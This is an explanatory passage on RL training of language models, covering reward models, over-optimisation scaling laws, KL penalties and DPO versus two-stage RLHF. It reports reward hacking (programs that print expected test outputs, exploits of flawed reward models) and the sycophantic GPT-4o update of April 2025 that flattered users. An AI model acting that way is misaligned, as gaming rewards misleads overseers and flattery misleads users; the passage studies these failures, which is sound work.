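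Sinha and colleagues removed the effect by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome within the group of samples. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus, while the modified version found all four. The change also gives training a new target distribution, with probabilities proportional to rewards. For the question about Australia's capital, that target is 0.667, 0 and 0.333, so the model would answer "I am not sure" a third of the time.

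### Diversity and calibration in trained models

Studies often find that trained models lose diversity. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising a reward made text less fluent or more repetitive. Kruszewski and colleagues cite studies that found less varied outputs after RL from human feedback and after RL with verifiers.

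Huang and colleagues report a more severe failure in Qwen and Phi models trained on reasoning tasks. They tested five versions of RL, including GRPO with a KL penalty, and in all five, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to a loss of distinct solution methods, and training that gave the model several methods for each problem prevented it. A model that concentrates on one working method should still be accurate, so their explanation also assumes that good accuracy requires a minimum number of methods. They offer a proof of this, but it relies on several assumptions about the data and the training settings, so the explanation is less certain than the drops themselves.

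Reward maximisation can also damage calibration, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose a model is given many two-option questions that it cannot tell apart, and option A is correct in 60 per cent of them. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the average rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the reference model is calibrated and β is 0.1, the RL target gives A a probability of 0.92. Accuracy rises from 52 to 58 per cent, but the model's probabilities no longer match how often each option is correct.

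OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RL than before it, which fits this calculation. The measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, do not separate the effect of the reward from that of other changes in post-training. Ouyang and colleagues saw no general rise in certainty when they tested InstructGPT for social bias with pairs of sentences. By default it was about as certain of its choices as GPT-3, but it became more certain when the prompt told it to be respectful.

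Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where a user may want only the single best output, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. This matters when mistakes have serious consequences. A model that has collapsed onto one answer gives that answer a probability near 1, whether it is right or wrong.

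## Reward models and what happens when they are optimised too far

The policy gradient and the KL-penalised target both take the reward R(x, y) as given, but nobody has a formula for the reward of an essay or a piece of advice. Developers therefore have people, or another model, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and train a network on these choices to give each response a score.

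### From comparisons to a score

The usual method assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 depends on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is a softmax over two options, with the scores as logits.

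| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

In the design that Lambert describes as the most common, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Training lowers the average over all comparisons of

−log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

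Like the pre-training loss, this loss is a cross-entropy, but the network predicts which of two responses the judge chose rather than which token came next. The gradient also has the same form as in pre-training. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up by 1 − P and the rejected one's down by the same amount. When the chosen response already scores 1 point higher, the push is 0.27, and when it scores 5 points higher, the push is almost zero.

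A reward model is therefore also trained by maximum likelihood, and its loss is lowest when its predictions match how often annotators chose each response. If they choose badly, it learns to predict bad choices. Suppose that annotators who don't look up the answer prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" 73 per cent of the time, and "Sydney" to "I am not sure" also 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three responses fit these choices. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a β of 0.5, the RL target becomes 0.934, 0.063 and 0.003. The model gives the right answer more often, but because the annotators preferred a wrong answer to "I am not sure", it admits uncertainty in about one in 350 responses instead of one in ten.

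### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences between them. Comparisons within prompts therefore determine only the differences between those scores, and each prompt can have its own arbitrary offset. This means that scores for different prompts are not necessarily comparable. For example, a poem that scores 3 may not answer its prompt any better than a proof that scores 1 answers a different prompt.

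These offsets mostly don't affect RL. They cancel in the advantage when the baseline comes from other responses to the same prompt, as in RLOO and GRPO, and they cancel in the optimum π* when Z rescales the probabilities. But if a developer compares raw scores across prompts, for instance to find the prompts that a model answers worst, the differences may reflect the offsets rather than the quality of the responses.

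The size of a score gap measures how consistently judges chose one response, not how much better that response was. If every judge prefers the version of an essay with one fewer typing error, the gap should be very large. In fact, the loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap grows. Llama 2's developers tried to account for the strength of each preference by adding a margin to the loss, based on graded ratings. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished, according to Lambert.

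Most datasets pool the choices of many people, which hides disagreement. If 60 per cent of raters always prefer response A and 40 per cent always prefer B, the fitted reward gap between them is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose A six times out of ten. RL then magnifies the majority's preference. When the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the target gives A a probability of 0.98. SFT on demonstrations from the same people, each writing the response they prefer, would have matched the 60/40 split.

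Pooled preferences can even be circular. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RL gets no signal for choosing among them, even though every rater had a definite order of preference.

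### How verifiers differ

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the judges with a verifier.

| | Reward model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Judgements, which a network extends to new responses | A rule or program |
| Scale | Any number, comparable only within a prompt | Usually 0 or 1, with a fixed meaning |
| Where it applies | Any responses that people can compare | Results that a program can check |
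| Typical fault | Wrong scores for unfamiliar responses | Full marks for responses that pass the check without doing the task |

A reward model becomes less reliable as responses grow less like its training data. A verifier has no training data, and its faults come instead from what its author left out. If five unit tests decide a program's reward, a program that just prints the five expected outputs earns full marks. A checker that reads only the final answer gives full marks to a proof in which two errors cancel. Researchers call raising a score through such flaws, instead of doing the task better, reward hacking, and the term applies to reward models as well as verifiers.

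The outcome reward model falls between the two. It is a network trained to predict whether a response is correct, using examples labelled by a verifier or dataset. It needs no pairs, and its loss is the cross-entropy on a single label, so its score can be read as the probability that the response is correct. But because the model is learned, it can be wrong about responses unlike its examples. Lambert points out that it learns nothing from these examples about faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

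### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model may also get high scores on new prompts, but a higher score no longer indicates a better response.

Measuring this with people is expensive, because every point on the curve requires new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold score, as the true quality of a response. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, usually on 90,000 of those labels. They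 then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

Gold scores first rose and then fell. They depended on the distance from the initial model, which Gao and colleagues measured as d, the square root of KL(π || π_initial). For best-of-n the KL needs no sampling, because it follows from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. With the initial model's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

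best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α / β | exp(α/β) |

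If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, best-of-n would peak at a KL of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 samples. Its gain would fall to zero at a KL of 16. In general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, and RL loses its gain at about 7.4 times.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start of training, so it cannot be right there.

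Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaks higher and at a larger KL. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas training on the same ones four times did not help. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

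RL used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so knowing what KL is safe for one method doesn't help much in choosing a safe KL for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the curves for the two methods were much more alike, and RL reached a higher peak gold score.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. A response with a proxy score 4 points above average then has a true score only 2 points above average, in expectation, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive noise. Under these assumptions, noise shrinks the improvement but can't make expected quality fall as the proxy score rises.

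Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's behaviour outside its training data. If the longer answer was usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn that length is good. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length stops helping or makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

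The experiment does not measure any difference between annotators' labels and what people actually want, because the gold model stands in for the labels. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), which Lambert recounts, came closer to human judgement. They split preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran RL against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This confirms that RL exploits the peculiarities of a particular reward model. The comparison would miss mistakes that the annotators made consistently, because these would appear in both halves.

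### Later tests of the law

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, which train directly on pairs of responses, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact equation. Correcting the objective for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so removing one known fault does not make a preference signal safe to optimise.

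*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that over-optimisation looks much the same across training methods and model sizes. It notes that the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

The fitted curves did not explain why quality should rise with the square root of the KL, or how far more comparisons would move the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives answers to both questions from a simple model. Suppose the true rewards of the initial model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Shifting the whole curve upwards raises the average with the smallest KL. A shift of Δ requires Δ² / 2σ² nats, so a KL of K can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The same calculation applies to a proxy's own scores, and it offers an explanation for the square-root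 growth that Bai and colleagues observed and that the Bayesian account of RL left unexplained.

The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average. Together the two limits give

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 3.8σ and 300,000 limit it to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by 37 per cent. A developer should accordingly let the KL grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, from about 7 nats to about 13 in this example. Beyond that point the bound is flat. It does not predict a decline, which requires a reward model that is wrong about the responses it scores highest.

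Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the fits explained the following shares of the variation in peak score:

| Peak gold score as a linear function of | Variation explained |
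|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

Returns to more data clearly diminish quickly. The choice between the first two rows is much less clear. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

The experiment also departs from the theory in ways that make the close fit a little surprising. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, but the proxies were tested only on new prompts. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the apparent benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues found similar results when they reweighted the initial model's samples to approximate the optimum of penalised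 RL, but they did not train a policy by RL or use human labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Lambert mentions that the model encouraged a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual training as SFT followed by RL, with a reward that combines several signals. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so a reward based on their clicks can make a model more likely to agree with them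 whether or not they are right. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

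The trial with users also included thumbs-up ratings among its measures, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. A model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well on both. The experiments with gold models avoid this problem because their gold score was independent of training by design. A company has to find a measure that its own reward has not already influenced.

The case is weaker evidence for the over-optimisation curve itself. OpenAI changed what the reward measured, which is different from optimising a fixed reward for too long, and it published neither reward curves nor KL values. It called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal.

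### Copied faults and discovered faults

A model trained to maximise likelihood reproduces the faults in its data about as often as they occur there. If no demonstration contains a certain kind of bad response, the SFT loss does not favour it, although the model can still generalise badly or invent facts, as earlier sections described.

RL can reinforce a bad answer when the reward model scores it too highly. Suppose that, for the question about Australia's capital, the reward model gives "Canberra" 2, "Sydney" 1 and "I am not sure" 0, as before, but gives 7 to a long answer that praises the question and never names a city. No such answer appears in the annotators' comparisons or the demonstrations, but the initial model writes it with a probability of one in a million. If training ever samples it, the update will strongly reinforce it.

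RL can lead a model to write high-scoring responses that the initial model would practically never have written, because each round of training samples from the distribution that the last round produced. For example, somewhat flattering answers may be much more common than those rare responses and score slightly higher than plain answers. Once RL has made them more probable, the model will also sample answers that are even more flattering, and some of those will score higher. Best-of-n always samples from the initial model, so its sampling distribution can't shift in this way, which is one reason it uses so much less KL than RL.

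Lambert gives a purer example of a discovered fault, in which models repeat rare tokens because an accident of the reward model's training gives those tokens high scores. Many real failures combine both kinds of fault. For example, annotators' mild preference for long or agreeable answers is a fault in the data, which the reward model copies. RL then makes the model's answers far longer or more agreeable than any the annotators saw.

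The distinction is one of degree when a developer trains on filtered samples. If a scorer selects the responses that SFT imitates, the selection can introduce the scorer's faults into the demonstrations, even though the loss is still a cross-entropy.

### Whether the KL penalty prevents it

The next table shows the penalised target for the flawed reward model. The exploit is the flattering answer, and β is again the coefficient of the KL penalty.

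| β | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

As the penalty weakens, the model first becomes more accurate and then almost completely useless. The exploit scores 5 points more than "Canberra", which is 600,000 times as likely under the reference model. The two are equally probable in the target when 5/β equals log 600,000, which gives a β of about 0.38. The penalty mostly suppresses the exploit at higher values of β, but the exploit dominates at lower ones.

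A developer cannot calculate this threshold in practice because it depends on the size of a flaw that nobody has found yet. A large β would be safer, but it holds back every rare response, including unusually good solutions. The penalty depends only on how improbable a response was under the reference model, not on whether its score is deserved.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether the KL penalty helps. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much like stopping early. At the same KL distance, penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable improvement in gold scores, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

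Lambert states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, although training may take more steps to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues' measurement seems the better guide because they compared runs directly, but they used only one experimental setting and one pair of model sizes.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) provides evidence that using a reference model works better than at least some alternatives. It compares the usual KL penalty with an objective that has no reference model and instead rewards the model for keeping its distribution spread out. In tests on the Pythia family of models, training with the KL penalty remained stable at a higher learning rate, while the alternative was prone to over-optimisation. The results also give reason not to treat any one KL value as safe. Under the alternative objective, KL grew steadily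 in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models without an immediate collapse, but similar values coincided with severe over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

A small average KL can also hide a serious problem. Suppose that, on one prompt in a thousand, a model switches completely to an exploit that the original model would produce only one time in a million. The KL on that prompt is about 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.014. Gao and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and that changes unrelated to the reward can also increase KL.

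The penalty and early stopping both limit how far training goes, but neither corrects the reward model's errors. Collecting new comparisons on the current model's responses can correct some of them, because annotators then see the responses that exploit those errors. Gao and colleagues calculate from their RL formula that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score, where β is a fitted constant. If β = 0.5 and the formula's other constant, α, is 1, covering a distance of 4 in one round gives a gold score of 1.2, and covering it in four rounds gives 4.

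That calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that every new reward model is as good as the first. It also fails for very many rounds, because each round would be too short for the formula to apply. And if annotators like the exploit, as some users liked GPT-4o's flattery, its score will stay high even after new comparisons are collected.

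## Why a reward model and RL can beat fitting preferences directly

Developers could skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to people's comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model and then using RL usually produces better models. The data processing inequality implies that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Sampling new responses from the policy adds no information about those preferences either, because no person judges the responses. Both methods also start from the same pre-trained network.

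### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known direct method is DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x). Solving this for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Read in this direction, the formula assigns a reward function to any policy, namely the one for which that policy would be optimal. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss becomes

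−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of a separate score. DPO is therefore maximum likelihood, applied to judges' choices instead of to text. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on both changes is β(1 − P), where P is the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the judge's actual choice.

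The annotators in the earlier example preferred "Sydney" to "I am not sure". With the same β and reference model, the DPO loss on their choices is lowest at exactly the probabilities of the RL target, so DPO would also make the model almost stop admitting uncertainty.

### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that this agreement holds generally under certain assumptions. The simplest version of the proof drops the reference model and adds the policy's entropy to the reward instead:

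1. The reward model and the directly fitted policy minimise the same loss. If they can express the same reward functions, they have the same best solutions.
2. RL with the entropy term minimises the reverse KL from the policy to a distribution proportional to exp(r), where r is the fitted reward.
3. If r is the log-probability under the directly fitted policy, then exp(r) is that policy's own distribution. The reverse KL is zero there, so RL returns the same policy.

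The theorem assumes that the two networks can express the same reward functions and that every stage of training reaches its exact optimum. When there is a reference model, it also assumes that the policy network can represent the policy with the lowest DPO loss of all possible policies, and the one with the lowest value of the same loss without the reference.

The theorem does not require the comparisons to cover every kind of response. However, it shows only that the sets of optima are the same. A large network can fit a finite number of comparisons in many ways, and the theorem does not predict which of these solutions training will find.

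### The summarisation experiments

To compare the routes in practice, Swamy and colleagues used about 93,000 human comparisons to train Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise forum posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model.

They also used the DPO loss for both routes, so that a difference between DPO and PPO could not explain the result. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst of them as a pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 prompts. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, in per cent, over three training runs:

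| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The number of gradient steps does not explain the gap. Online DPO from the SFT model took as many steps as one pass of offline DPO, and online DPO after offline DPO took as many steps as two passes. The online runs also used no additional human judgements.

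GPT-4o's judgements might be biased towards something that online training happens to produce, so Swamy and colleagues also measured the models on the likelihood of the comparisons combined with a KL penalty, which requires no outside judge. A round of online DPO improved the offline model on this measure too.

### Other explanations for the gap

One explanation is that feedback on the model's own samples is more useful than feedback on other responses. Swamy and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the same comparisons used to fit preferences directly, and that in principle one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. The samples therefore add no information about preferences, but they could still make a good policy easier to find.

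Song and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation, based on the KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy's own responses, which offline DPO never uses, so offline DPO may fail to keep the policy near the reference model. Against this, Swamy and colleagues point out that adding an explicit reverse-KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, that some methods do well with no reference model, and that both routes in their experiment used the same regulariser. The last point is weak, because the same formula can restrain the policy differently when the training pairs come from the policy itself.

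A third possibility is that online training is an easier optimisation problem. Redundant samples might help, as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original squares determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the SFT data, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs. The win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent for the larger.

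Developers also often train reward models on more varied data than policies, so the advantage might come from reward models making better use of variety. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from pairs of summaries generated by the SFT model alone, with GPT-4o choosing the better one. Online training kept its advantage on this data, where offline DPO reached 56.8 per cent and a further round of online DPO raised this to 65.2.

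The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, and Swamy and colleagues did find a difference when they tested this. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, the likelihood score on held-out comparisons was 0.593 for the separate reward model, 0.567 for a version of DPO without a reference model, and 0.526 for DPO's implied reward. The three models ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many samples. But the held-out comparisons resembled the training data, so the separate reward model was better even on familiar material. Swamy and colleagues still had to explain why two networks with the same starting weights and data should differ.

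### Judging as a simpler task than writing

Their own explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than writing a good one. A small change to a familiar example shows how this can happen even when both networks have the same size. Suppose a reward is 1 for a summary that ends well and 0 for any other, whatever its first word. Under the reference model, summaries that begin with "A" end well half the time, and those that begin with "The" end well a tenth of the time. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of "A" over "The" by

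(0.5e² + 0.5) / (0.1e² + 0.9) ≈ 2.6

The reward doesn't depend on the first word, but the policy has to learn how each first word affects the ending. In general, each token's probability in the optimal policy depends on the rewards of all the ways the response might continue.

Swamy and colleagues propose that networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, so the comparisons are enough to learn a simple reward function. RL then computes the best policy for that reward. Together, the two stages search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO searches all policies. By a second theorem, the two-stage method gives the maximum-likelihood policy within this smaller set if RL reaches its optimum exactly. On this account, RL is useful because there is no convenient way to impose the same restriction on DPO directly.

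If rewards are simple, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than a 6.9-billion-parameter policy selected summaries from its samples almost as well as a reward model of the policy's size. Giving a 1.4-billion-parameter policy a larger reward model brought no clear benefit. However, the number or quality of the comparisons may have limited every reward model equally. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models helped when they tested a wider range of sizes and used much stronger optimisation.

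The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues constructed two such cases with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, the policy has almost no planning to do. Offline DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO won 23.2.
- **Matching a hidden summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference text. A judge would have to know each hidden reference text, and with that knowledge writing the answer would be trivial. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and the online round 0.352, while a second offline pass scored 0.358.

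Both results match the prediction, but neither isolates the cause. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so 25 two-word summaries of one post may have given the reward model few distinct summaries to rank. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that is not given the reference text will probably predict the score badly, and online training against a bad reward model should not help, whichever explanation is correct.

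A test with less data was also inconclusive. The hypothesis implies that the gap between offline and online DPO should vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the whole policy. In the test, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the number of comparisons shrank. Swamy and colleagues infer that even the full dataset is far too small to close the gap, which may be right but leaves the prediction untested.

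Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one task and one family of small models, and nobody independently measured how complex judging or writing is. Every run used the DPO loss, so none tested a policy gradient. They also sampled once before each online round instead of continually. The experiments therefore show the benefit of ranking a policy's own responses with a reward model, and full RL might gain more or less. The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage will be larger on long tasks that require planning, such as agent tasks.

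### Sensitivity to wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason why DPO's implied reward generalises worse. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, so raising the score of one response in training tends to raise the scores of others with similar representations, which often have similar meanings. DPO's implied reward depends instead on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "Canberra" more probable can make "It's Canberra" less probable, so the implied reward of this correct paraphrase may fall.

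One test used statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, in a few fixed wordings. Both kinds of reward model ranked these wordings perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still always right, but the implied reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so training had taught it to prefer paraphrases of the rejected responses.

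Razin and colleagues found a less extreme pattern when they trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat data. Separate reward models usually did better on ordinary test data and on paraphrased and translated responses. The implied reward did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for the models. Separate reward models therefore do not generalise better to every kind of unfamiliar data.

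Razin and colleagues also dispute the generation-verification explanation. They prove that an implied reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ / β). For example, if δ / β is 5, the factor is about 148. If a policy started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of generating a correct response, its implied reward could separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly while that chance rose to no more than about 148 in a trillion.

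One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the implied reward ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, against 98.0 for a separate reward model, yet it could not produce a single correct route. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to judge responses without learning to write correct ones. The experiment does not show how to get a good policy from the comparisons.

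The explanations make different predictions for very short responses. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses with the internal representations held fixed, the implied reward's accuracy stays at chance on tokens absent from training, while a separate reward model can rank them correctly. The generation-verification account predicts almost no advantage from a separate reward model at that length. The near-tie on two-word summaries favours the generation-verification account, although that test measured summary quality, not accuracy on new wording.

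### When fitting preferences directly works better

The advantage of the two-stage method also depends on the quality of the reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both networks can express what they need to learn. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, they compare the routes by true reward minus the KL penalty:

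| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage method at least as good | Either may be better |

When the policy model is too limited to represent the optimal policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, the two-stage method can still find the best policy available. DPO may produce a worse one because it fits the comparisons instead of maximising the reward, and online DPO does not always correct this. When only the reward model is too limited, its errors carry over into the policy trained with RL, while DPO avoids them because it does not train a separate reward model.

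Shi and colleagues reproduced both cases with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They treated an existing model's score as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RL the true reward, RL did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better.

A reward model can also have an advantage when both networks are adequate but data are limited. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of d possible features. A reward model can exploit this, but the optimal policy also depends on the reference model, so it may depend on all d features. With n comparisons, the squared error in the estimated reward falls roughly as k log d / n for the reward model and d / n for DPO. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO for the same error,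 ignoring constant factors.

The proof covers an artificial task with two-token responses, and this rate requires a feature-selection method that may be too slow in practice. A faster method has a bound of √(k log d / n), which is no better than DPO's d / n at the sample sizes where Shi and colleagues prove that DPO must do badly.

Their experiments support the practical claim more directly. They used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons about safety or general quality, and when data were scarce, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implied reward. The held-out scores from the summarisation experiments and the results on paraphrases also support this, so the separate reward model's advantage on limited data is fairly well established, but the reason for it is still disputed.

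## How far imitation and RL are the same objective

Most arguments that imitation and RL share an objective start from the log-derivative identity, ∇p = p ∇log p. Let p be the model's probability of one response. If that response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, RL follows ∇p. If the same response is used as a demonstration, SFT follows ∇log p. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the RL gradient is p times as long.

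Suppose that, for the question about Australia's capital, only "I am not sure" earns a reward.

| Answer | Probability | RL push | SFT push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | −0.03 | −0.30 |
| I am not sure | 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.90 |

Each RL push is exactly a tenth of the corresponding SFT push because the rewarded answer has a probability of 0.1. For this prompt, a developer could turn one update into the other by changing the learning rate. No single learning rate would make the updates match across a whole dataset, because the probability of the rewarded answer differs between prompts and changes during training.

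### SFT as RL with a reward for exact matches

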